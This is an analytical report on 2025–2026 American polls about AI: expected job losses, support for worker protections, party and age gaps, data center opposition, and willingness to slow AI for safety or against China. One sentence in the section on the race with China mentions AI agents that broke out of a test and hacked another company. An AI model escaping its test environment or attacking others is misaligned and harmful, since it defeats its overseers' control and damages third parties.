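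Brookings, a research institution in Washington, sorts policies for protecting workers into four groups. "Brakes" slow the change by limiting automation, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, and "buffers" strengthen the safety net. "Shifts" make larger changes, such as to the length of the work week or to who shares in the wealth AI produces. Someone who wants brakes and someone who wants buffers could give AP-NORC the same answer, even though they disagree about whether to save the job.

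Other polls are not much more specific. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that almost 75 percent of Americans in a March Ipsos poll thought the government needed to act to prevent job losses from AI. Preventing job losses sounds more like slowing AI than helping workers who lose their jobs, but it could mean many things. In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 69 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but it had no question about preventing job losses.

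### What people expect to happen to jobs

Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that view spread quickly in the year before the AP-NORC poll. Quinnipiac University asked the same questions of 1,562 adults in April 2025 and 1,397 in March 2026, using live interviewers who called randomly chosen telephone numbers.

| Answer | April 2025 (%) | March 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer job opportunities | 56 | 70 |
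| AI will mean more job opportunities | 13 | 7 |
| AI will not make much difference | 24 | 18 |
| Employed people concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 21 | 30 |

Sampling error can't account for either increase. The second is less certain because the two polls included only 867 and 800 employed people, but the 9-point rise still exceeds the comparison's margin of error of about 6 points. The rise looks smaller when measured from May 2023, when the figure was 24 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

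Two months later CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults online and got a similar result: 65 percent thought AI would decrease the number of jobs in the country, 18 percent thought it would increase the number, and 17 percent expected no effect. More respondents said AI companies were trying to encourage replacing human workers (78 percent) than making tasks easier (68 percent).

According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), 67 percent of the same people thought the government's policies probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Those who thought so were especially likely to expect job losses. Appropriate use covers much more than jobs, but if opinion held steady until September, at least 47 percent of adults (80 + 67 − 100) both rate worker protection highly and doubt that the government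 will ensure AI is used appropriately.

How pessimistic people seem about jobs also depends on the wording of the question. In the same week as the March telephone poll, Ipsos (2026) asked people whether they agreed that AI would create new jobs and opportunities to make up for the ones lost, and 41 percent did. Only 25 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected the number of opportunities to rise or stay about the same. The hopeful wording of the Ipsos statement probably led some people to agree without much thought. Even more people agreed with a conditional statement. In The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Milken Institute–Harris Poll Listening Project* (2026), 69 percent thought AI could create more opportunity than it eliminates "with the right approach". Some of them presumably still expect fewer jobs because they doubt that anyone will take that approach.

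### Why fewer people fear for their own job

The 70 percent and 30 percent figures seem contradictory, and the difference in who was asked each question probably explains little of the gap. Retired people can expect fewer jobs without having one to lose, but working people were just as pessimistic about the job market as everyone else. In March, 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities.

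Both answers can be correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. Job opportunities can also shrink without anyone being fired, when companies stop replacing people who leave. And AI can hurt workers without making their jobs "obsolete", as when a translator's pay falls because clients now want her only to correct a machine's work.

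More people do say they're worried when the question is milder. In February and March the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how worried people were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Twenty-nine percent of all adults were very or somewhat worried, but 30 percent of adults weren't working. Among working adults, the share was about 41 percent (29 / 70). That survey was online, and people may admit worries online that they wouldn't tell an interviewer, so the mention of hours may not explain the whole difference.

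Worry also grows when the question includes other people. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports on an Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in June. Workers' fears for their own jobs could explain part of that result. If 30 percent of workers fear for their own job, and the fears of two workers who live together are unrelated, then at least one of them is afraid in 51 percent of such homes (1 − 0.7²). But many households have only one worker or none, so people must also worry about relatives who aren't worried themselves. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a survey of about 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group. In that survey, 73 percent worried about job losses in the country, only 11 points more than the 62 percent who worried about the effect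 on themselves or people close to them.

Some of the gap is probably wishful thinking. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac who commented on the March results, said people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out. The pattern also predates the recent alarm. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* found that 62 percent expected AI to have a major impact on jobholders over the next 20 years, but far fewer expected a major impact on themselves.

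Headlines about workers' fear of AI can overstate what a survey found. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 52 percent of workers earning under $50,000 were "fearful or unclear" about how AI could affect their jobs. That figure includes people who were unsure about the effect, so it doesn't show that most lower-wage workers felt threatened.

### Young workers

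Polls conflict on whether young people are the most pessimistic. In the March telephone poll, 81 percent of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) expected fewer opportunities, a larger share than in any older generation. In the CBS poll, adults under 30 were the least pessimistic age group, at 57 percent. CBS suggested that young people worry less because they know AI better, but in the telephone poll Generation Z knew AI best and was still the most pessimistic.

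Other surveys with randomly recruited samples don't support the CBS result. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 73 percent of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024 and level with people aged 30 to 64. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs, compared with 50 percent of those 65 and older. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and young people who volunteer for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. But that can't fully explain the CBS result. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) used the same panel and found that 60 percent of adults under 30 worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families rely on, a higher share than among older adults.

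Young people's worry seems to be about finding work. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 26 percent of employed members of Generation Z were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete, compared with 34 percent of employed millennials, though both groups in the sample were small.

The labor market evidence fits this narrower worry better than it fits a general collapse in jobs. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. Most American workers weren't seeing cuts at their employers either. In the first-quarter survey by Gallup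 (2026), 34 percent said their employer was hiring and expanding, more than said it was cutting back, and another 45 percent reported no change. This evidence doesn't refute the 70 percent, who were making a prediction, but it suggests that what they predicted hadn't yet happened across the job market as a whole.

### Measures that people support

Most of the specific measures pollsters ask about get majority support. The broadest list from a business-friendly sponsor comes from the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, and The Harris Poll. They asked about advance notice of AI-related staffing changes, mandatory assessments of AI's impact on a workforce, government-funded community college training, tax incentives, portable benefits that follow a worker from job to job, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. According to The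 Next Big Think's *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* (2026), at least 57 percent of workers and 82 percent of business leaders supported each one. Eighty-one percent of Americans also wanted the government to start preparing transition programs now.

None of the measures on that list would stop a company from replacing its staff. Notice and assessments might slow the process, and the rest would help people after they lose their jobs. The measures would require fairly little of employers, which may be why the leaders liked them even more than the workers did.

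More people want companies to protect workers who lose their jobs to AI than companies say they do so. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, asked corporate leaders in 2026 what they were already doing. Twenty-seven percent said they gave advance notice of layoffs caused by AI, 31 percent said they offered support to the people laid off, and 13 percent said they paid into an industry-wide fund for displaced workers. In a poll of the public for the same organization, support fell as the demand on companies grew: 66 percent wanted companies to give notice, 57 percent wanted them to help with the transition, and a bare majority of 51 percent wanted them to pay into a fund.

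The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, found much higher support in its own April survey. The Stand, a union news site, reports that more than 9 in 10 respondents supported most of the workplace rules it proposed, including requirements for training, transparency and accountability. Even the right to form unions more easily, the kind of rule employers resist most, had 75 percent support. Figures this high are weak evidence of priorities, because almost anyone can approve of training and accountability when no particular employer has to pay for them.

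The most far-reaching proposal is public ownership. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) describes a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight, in which 69 percent supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock to a public wealth fund, as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders proposes. That support is remarkably high, but few people had heard of the idea a year or two before, so it is unclear how much of the support would last once people heard arguments against it.

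### Support after a counterargument

The largest test of this kind comes from CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). CSAIP develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, so it has a stake in the result. The polling firm Blue Rose Research ran the survey, which tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people. The method was tougher than a simple list because respondents read a very short argument for a policy and another against it, then chose to support or oppose it, with no "undecided" option.

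CSAIP reports the results as net support, meaning the share in favor minus the share against. Because everyone had to choose, a net score of +40 means 70 percent were in favor and 30 percent against.

| Net support after both arguments | Number of policies, out of 79 | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| At least +40 | about 12 | 70 percent or more |
| At least +15 (including those above) | 48 | 57.5 percent or more |
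| Above zero (including those above) | 61 | more than half |

Labor market and job training policies kept significantly more support than policies on taxes, income support, or new forms of ownership. People did favor taxing corporations and the wealthy when the money went to training, apprenticeships, or care work. CSAIP also found that taxes and ownership were the least familiar ways of dealing with AI's effects. The 69 percent support for public ownership of AI companies looks less firm than similar figures for retraining, because a good counterargument can more easily change people's minds about an unfamiliar idea.

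However, most of the costs in these surveys would fall on companies and rich people. A respondent who supports retraining after reading one sentence against it has not agreed to pay higher taxes for it, or to pay more for groceries because a warehouse had to keep its staff.

Two questions from March did ask people to weigh jobs against something else. When Ipsos asked whether the potential benefits of AI outweigh the potential job loss, 40 percent agreed and 52 percent disagreed. In early 2023, when the wording was slightly longer, 38 percent agreed and 43 percent disagreed. Over those three years, the share who didn't know fell from 19 percent to 8, and disagreement rose more than agreement.

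Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people to choose between helping workers, even at the expense of tech profits, and letting American companies innovate. *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis* (torre.news, 2026) reports that people thought the government should put workers first. But the wording favored that answer. The innovation option described companies profiting while eliminating American jobs, while the worker option mentioned no comparable downside for the public, such as slower growth or higher prices. A fair version would have told people what they might lose under each option. The result shows that people rank displaced workers above tech companies' profits, which is a much easier choice than accepting losses of their own to help those workers.

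### Are people just gloomy about the economy?

Americans' views of the economy have been negative on balance for years (CBS News, 2025), and people who expect everything to get worse will expect the same of AI. Only 33 percent rated the economy good in October 2025 (CBS News, 2025), and 34 percent did in February 2026 (CBS News, 2026). Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters experience the cost of living and the rise of AI as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. On this view, polls on AI and jobs mostly measure discontent with the cost of living.

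Pessimism about AI and jobs grew by 14 points between spring 2025 and March 2026, while people's own finances held steady or improved on three Ipsos measures. General gloom should rise and fall with people's finances, so it doesn't seem to explain the growing expectation of job losses.

| Share of adults | April or May 2025 (%) | March 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to mean fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56 | 70 |
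| Have no money left for things they want after paying bills (Ipsos) | 41 | 34 |
| Worry about paying all their bills each month (Ipsos) | 40 | 39 |
| Believe they will be better off than their parents (Ipsos) | 44 | 55 |

Finances worsened in between, with 48 percent having no money left in September 2025, but they had recovered by March. Reuters noted in June that the economy had posted strong job gains in recent months, while half of adults feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work.

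People also expect AI to affect different areas differently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 58 percent expected a negative impact on jobs over ten years, but only 38 percent expected one on the economy, and 57 percent expected a positive impact on medical research. Annenberg asked the jobs question a few months after the other two, but people's overall view of AI's impact hardly changed in between. General pessimism about AI would not explain why people were 20 points more negative about jobs than about the economy.

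The objection is stronger against the AP-NORC result itself. People may say it is very important to protect workers from AI because they think the government should protect workers from anything, and CSAIP's survey offers some support for this. Of the 79 policies it tested, 48 mentioned AI, and 31 of those had majority support. If CSAIP's overall total of 61 policies with majority support was counted the same way, then 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI had a majority too. CSAIP included those as a baseline and may have picked popular ones. Even so, people were at least as willing to support ordinary economic help as help designed for AI, and someone like Theusch might not care which kind paid for his retraining.

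## Where do Democrats and Republicans agree, and where do they differ?

Democrats and Republicans agree on the two aims the public rates highest, human control and protecting workers. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties called these aims highly important, and that the parties also matched on promoting innovation. About 8 in 10 adults rated each of the top two aims highly, so support within each party is presumably close to that. At that level, the margin of error for comparing the parties is about 5 points, so the poll could miss a small difference between them.

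Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to innovation, but both parties are divided on it, and only about half of adults rated it highly. With about 80 percent of each party rating human control highly, a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican would give the same answer about it roughly 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They would give the same answer about innovation only about half the time, as would two randomly chosen Democrats.

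The parties differ on the other three aims. According to Ortutay and Sanders, Republicans are more likely to rate economic growth and competition with countries such as China highly, and Democrats are more likely to rate minimizing environmental harm highly. Labow calls the partisan differences sharp but names only the environment and foreign competition, so the gap on growth is probably the smallest of the three.

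It seems odd that Republicans put more weight than Democrats do on growth and China but not on innovation, which is supposed to help with both. Perhaps people recognize growth, China and the environment from older political arguments, while neither party has made innovation its cause. Democrats and Republicans don't differ much in how they expect AI to affect U.S. relations with China. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 47 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans expected a negative effect. Only about 5 percent of each party expected a positive one, and about 3 in 10 weren't sure.

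### The gap on the pace of AI

Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans say AI is developing too fast. That 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, based on AP-NORC's figures, so the true gap is probably between about 16 and 28 points.

It is less certain that most Republicans think AI is moving too fast than that the parties differ on the question. With a margin of error of 4.7 points, the true Republican figure could be from 49 to 59 percent. Ortutay and Sanders describe it as "only about half". Even 49 percent would be far higher than the 8 percent of all adults who think AI is moving too slowly.

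### Age and party divide people on different questions

In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 expressed more concern about AI than those 60 and older. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July allows a comparison between this age gap and the party gap, though its oldest group starts at 65 rather than 60.

| Answer, June–July 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap (points) | Under 30 (%) | 65 and older (%) | Age gap (points) |
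|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41 | 36 | 5 | 47 | 30 | 17 |
| AI's impact on jobs will be negative | 66 | 50 | 16 | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| AI's impact on the environment will be negative | 58 | 37 | 21 | 67 | 35 | 32 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69 | 54 | 15 | 70 | 57 | 13 |

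Democrats and Republicans differ most on the government's record on AI, and may not differ at all on whether AI will be bad for the country overall. Young adults are much more pessimistic about AI than older adults, but about as likely to say that the government has done too little. The margin of error is 7 or 8 points for the party gaps, and about 11 points for the age gaps because the age groups are small.

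The party gap on regulation could partly reflect who was in power, since Democrats have an extra reason to fault a Republican administration, whatever they think of AI. That makes it more striking that 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little while their own party ran it.

The age gap on the environment is wider than the party gap, though some of it comes from older people who didn't give an opinion. Twenty-three percent of those 65 and older were unsure, compared with 5 percent of adults under 30. Among people who gave an opinion, the age gap is about 25 points.

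The figures on jobs also help explain the agreement about workers. Half of Republicans expect AI to have a negative impact on jobs, but about 8 in 10 want the government to protect workers. If the two polls are comparable, at least 30 percent of Republicans want protection without expecting a negative impact.

### Concern about the environment

AP-NORC studied the environmental priority in more detail in a separate poll with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), interviewing 3,424 adults in July and publishing the results on 16 September. The sample combined AmeriSpeak members with volunteers from opt-in panels, and NORC used the TrueNorth method to adjust for the bias volunteers can introduce. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is only as reliable as that adjustment. The interviews took place before the September debate about slowing AI down, so that debate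 can't have influenced the answers.

Fifty-three percent of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent in 2025 (Labow 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). AP-NORC (2025) interviewed 3,154 adults in September for the earlier poll, which had a margin of error of 2.4 points. The 12-point rise is much too large to be sampling error, since the margin for the change is about 3.3 points (√(2.2² + 2.4²)). The share who thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment also rose, from 33 to 47 percent.

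Concern grew fastest among adults under 30. In 2025, 38 percent of them were highly concerned, about the same as other age groups. By July 2026, 60 percent were, the highest of any age group. If adults under 30 make up about a fifth of all adults, they account for 4 to 5 points of the 12-point overall rise. Concern among older adults must also have risen, by 9 or 10 points.

Democrats account for much of the rise in concern about AI's environmental impact. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, report that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half the year before. About 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* put the gap between the parties at 13 points in 2025, the smallest for any industry in that poll. Republican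 concern must therefore have been somewhere in the 30s in 2025, and it has risen by only a few points since. The gap has roughly doubled, to about 25 points.

Age may again be part of the reason, since young adults are more likely to be Democrats. Still, the public now worries more about AI's environmental impact than about that of some older sources of pollution. Only about 3 in 10 adults were highly concerned about the impact of meat production or air travel.

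### Why data centers worry both parties

The same poll found much more agreement about data centers. A majority of adults were highly concerned about the centers' effect on local electricity prices or water supply, and most were at least somewhat concerned about power outages. About 6 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, supported limiting the number of new data centers. Most people in both parties also wanted data centers to pay for the electric grid upgrades they require.

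People can object to a data center for reasons that have little to do with environmentalism. A Republican who doubts that humans are changing the climate may still worry about a higher electricity bill. In a poll from late July and early August by the opinion website Issues & Insights (2026) and the pollster TIPP, 37 percent said higher electricity costs would concern them most if a large data center opened near their community. Another 21 percent chose demand on the electrical grid.

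The general environmental priority, by contrast, is likely to remind people of climate change, on which the parties are far apart. In the AP-NORC and EPIC poll, 68 percent of Democrats but 34 percent of Republicans said human activity was the main cause of climate change. A rule requiring data centers to use clean energy, such as wind or solar, raises the same disagreement. About 8 in 10 Democrats supported it, compared with 56 percent of Republicans.

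A large majority of Republicans supported protecting conservation lands and wildlife, and 6 in 10 supported incentives for new renewable energy projects. They may rate "minimizing environmental harm" lower as a general aim but still support many of the measures it would involve.

The location of data centers probably adds to the agreement between the parties. Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a Pew Research Center analysis showing that 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, but that companies plan to build most of the new ones in rural areas, where many voters are Republicans. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, described data centers' water use as "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". People who live far from any construction may not think about the issue much. Mary Fisher, a retired Republican in Jacksonville, Florida, said she hadn't seen any data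 centers go up in her neighborhood and that the issue hadn't come to her attention.

PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) is the AP's story on this poll under a new headline. The headline is fair for limits on data center construction, but the story also reports the wide gap between the parties in concern about AI's environmental impact. Even on data centers, how united the parties look depends on the question. The first row below comes from the Issues & Insights poll and the second from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The third comes from a Politico/Public First poll comparing 2024 Harris and Trump voters, described in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

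| Question | Democrats or Harris voters (%) | Republicans or Trump voters (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about data centers | 79 | 73 | 6 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| Oppose a data center within 3 miles of home | 53 | 33 | 20 |

The polls used different samples and answer options, so the levels aren't comparable. Oddly, for example, fewer people opposed a data center within 3 miles than one "in their area". But the gaps between the parties suggest that Republicans who worry about data centers are less likely than Democrats to oppose building them. They also see more benefits. Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican in Arlington, Virginia, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers help keep the country competitive and bring in construction workers, but that he worries about how much electricity they use.

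*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for a statewide moratorium on new data center construction softens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that views had worsened since January but that many adults were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

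### Is the party gap widening?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked three of the same questions in both February–March and June–July. It reinterviewed 93 percent of the first group, and its August tables define the parties the same way for both waves.

| Answer | Party gap, Feb.–March (points) | Party gap, June–July (points) | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
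| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 24 | 22 | +3 | +5 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 18 | 15 | +12 | +15 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 7 | 5 | −4 | −2 |

All three gaps between the parties shrank by 2 or 3 points, but those changes are too small to be evidence that the parties are converging. The margin of error for a change in a gap is about 10 points if the waves are treated as separate samples, and somewhat smaller in practice because most respondents took part in both waves. A large widening is unlikely, but the gaps could still have grown by a few points.

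The change in opinion on data centers is much clearer. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both waves, opposition rose by 12.5 points in four months, with a margin of error of less than 4 points. It rose in both parties. The Washington Examiner says hostility to data centers has grown faster among Democrats, but the Annenberg figures don't support this. They show opposition rising by 3 points more among Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error.

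These results are consistent with the growing gap in concern about the environment. That gap developed over about ten months rather than four, and Annenberg asked about AI's environmental impact only in the summer, so its survey can't show a trend. Annenberg's second wave also ended in July, before the last months of the midterm campaign and before Trump spoke against a slowdown. In September, YouGov found a 24-point party gap in the share calling AI's risks very serious, far more than the 5 points in Annenberg's question about overall impact. The difference could mean the parties moved apart over the summer, but the questions and samples also differed.

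### Is AI a partisan issue?

AI is arguably not a partisan issue yet. Both parties want human control and protection for workers, and most people in both say the government has done too little to regulate AI. In Navigator Research's *views of ai and data centers*, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. The parties also agree on subjects that AP-NORC's list of aims left out. Annenberg found that 74 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm privacy, and 66 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans expected it to harm children's safety online. Partisans also have little reason yet to follow their party on AI, since only about half of each side thinks its own party would handle it better.

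The evidence that AI is becoming partisan along older lines is strongest for the environment, where AP-NORC's polls show the gap between the parties growing over time. The September poll also found gaps on economic growth and China, but it doesn't show whether they are new. Republicans who want to compete with China over AI may well have wanted to compete with it over steel and ships before AI became an issue. These gaps could matter a great deal if politicians present AI mainly as a contest with China or a threat to the climate, but they don't show that people have divided over AI itself.

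The September poll was also an early test of whether Republicans would follow Trump, because AP-NORC began its interviews 11 days after he played down the need to check AI development. Some may have changed their minds after he spoke, but 54 percent of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast.

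## What would people give up to make AI safer?

People can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast or that human control is extremely important without giving anything up. Most of the people who rated innovation highly in the AP-NORC poll also want human control, but we can't tell from their ratings what they would choose if control meant slower development, weaker growth or a Chinese lead in AI.

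To find out what people would give up, pollsters have to make them choose. Some ask people to pick between two goals. Others ask whether people would support a policy "even if" it had a particular drawback. In both cases, the pollster decides which drawback to mention and how bad it sounds, which can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Speed

People are most willing to give up speed. In late September, while AP-NORC was doing its interviews, a Quinnipiac University poll found 86 percent in favor of mandatory independent safety standards for AI companies and 9 percent against. The pollsters had asked whether people would want such a rule "even if it slows down AI development".

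For many of them, though, slower development is no sacrifice. Nearly two-thirds of adults told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, and they would see "even if it slows down" as a second benefit. The answers of people who don't want a slowdown for its own sake are better evidence of what Americans would give up for safety.

Another Quinnipiac question helps identify them. It offered four views of what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent thought they should slow down. The other 23 percent chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion. Even if everyone in the first two groups supported the standards, they would account for only 77 of the 86 percentage points of support. At least 9 percent of respondents, or about two in five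 of the remaining 23 percent, must therefore support the standards even if development slows, though they hadn't asked companies to slow down or stop.

### Stopping altogether

Support for halting the development of more powerful AI is much less stable. It depends mostly on what else people can choose.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which the London firm Public First conducted online from 13 to 15 September. Forty-eight percent said AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks. Thirty-one percent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The poll didn't offer slowing down as an option, so some people who would have chosen it in the Quinnipiac poll presumably chose the pause.

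In June, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research had shown that such systems would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the same ban by 66 percent to 21.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute's survey asked people to judge several approaches to AI development one at a time. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Those figures add up to well over 100 percent, so more than a third of adults must have supported both, even though a company can't do both at once.

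| Survey | Alternative to a halt | Support for a halt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety measures | 21 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down, and two other options | 30 |
| Politico, September 2026 | Continuing, for the benefits | 48 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63 |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | None, because people judged it by itself | just under 67 |

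The surveys differ in date, sample and wording, so small differences in the table mean little. The overall pattern is easier to trust because the largest difference occurred within a single poll. Roughly 20 to 30 percent of Americans want a halt when they could have a milder safeguard, and many others will accept a halt if the only alternative is to carry on as before.

The AI Policy Institute interprets its own result similarly, as more a rejection of having no rules than a call for prohibition. Its figures also imply that at least 44 percent preferred the middle position, mandatory safety measures, to both alternatives, since 78 percent preferred it to no regulation and 66 percent preferred it to the ban (78 + 66 − 100 = 44).

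The same thing happened with local data centers. Fifty-seven percent preferred having no data center to having one without AI-specific rules. When the data center came with safety rules and job protections, only 38 percent wanted to keep it out, and 47 percent would allow it.

The institute says it ran survey experiments on several items, showing different versions to separate parts of the sample, but its published questions don't include the number of people who saw each version. If half the sample saw each version, the institute's stated margin of error would imply a margin of about 8 points for the difference between versions, far smaller than the swings of 42 and 19 points.

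### The race with China

President Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would benefit from it. Pollsters have asked the public about versions of this argument several times and gotten very different results.

The most lopsided result comes from a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). Eight in 10 favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a tougher question that the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules even if this might give China the lead in AI.

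Politico's September poll found no such majority. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's conclusion that people are "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind".

| Survey | Cautious choice | Cost or competing aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 for caution |
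| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly ceding the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks | The benefits of advanced AI | 48 to 31 for a pause |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk to humanity | Possibly falling behind | Split |

The Fox News question involves the smallest sacrifice. "Careful" is an appealing word, and China comes up only as a reason to prefer the other option. A voter could favor careful development and still expect the United States to stay ahead. The Change Research question makes losing the lead part of the cautious choice, which makes that choice harder. But the policy is stricter rules, and people may doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead. In Politico's question, the policy is to slow down, so falling behind is a much more believable result.

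The two Politico results are useful to compare because they come from the same sample. Pausing led by 17 points when the alternative was to continue for the benefits of AI. That lead disappeared when the question was about slowing down and possibly falling behind a rival. Other differences between the questions could explain some of the change, but people seem to worry more about falling behind than about a vague loss of benefits.

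Timing probably doesn't explain the difference between April and September. Over the summer, AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, which should have made people more willing to slow down. But Trump's remarks about China on 13 September, the first day of the Politico interviews, could have pushed his supporters the other way.

Trump voters were already close to evenly divided before anyone mentioned China. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they preferred a pause to continued development by only 44 percent to 40, while Harris voters did so by 58 to 28. Even if all 2,064 respondents had been Trump voters, the margin of error for a 4-point lead would be about 4 points, so it is unclear which side was ahead among Trump voters.

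Some people who see a risk that AI could destroy humanity still don't want a pause. In the same poll, 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Together they make up 63 percent of respondents, but only 48 percent wanted a pause. So at least 15 percent of respondents, or about a quarter of those who saw at least a moderate risk, didn't choose to pause.

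People evidently want both safety and a lead over China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the Quinnipiac poll, reports that 81 percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least half of adults (81 + 69 − 100) hold both views, though the story notes that the poll doesn't show how they would rank the two. The 69 percent is well above the share who rated competition with China highly in the AP-NORC poll, but it may include people who called staying ahead only "somewhat important", just as Quinnipiac's 91 percent for guardrails includes people who gave that answer.

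Change Research found the same combination in March 2025. A majority of the 2,299 voters it surveyed wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. Swartz concludes that most voters choose safety when they can't have both. That fits the questions about rules, but the Politico poll suggests that it doesn't hold for a deliberate slowdown.

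It isn't clear what "falling behind" means to people. In June, the Pew Research Center found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, though many weren't sure. People who think China already leads can't be afraid of losing the lead, but they might think a slowdown would make a bad position worse. Or they might think the race is already lost and safety is a better goal.

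China can also be a reason for more rules. In its June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, and 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. Only 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Democrats and Republicans answered almost alike. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Republicans cared more about competing with China, and the public as a whole rated innovation slightly higher than that competition. The word "enemies" makes the AI Policy Institute's first option sound like defense, which is easier for both parties to support than winning a race. That option also implies restrictions, and 64 percent supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries after reading that such limits could hurt American companies.

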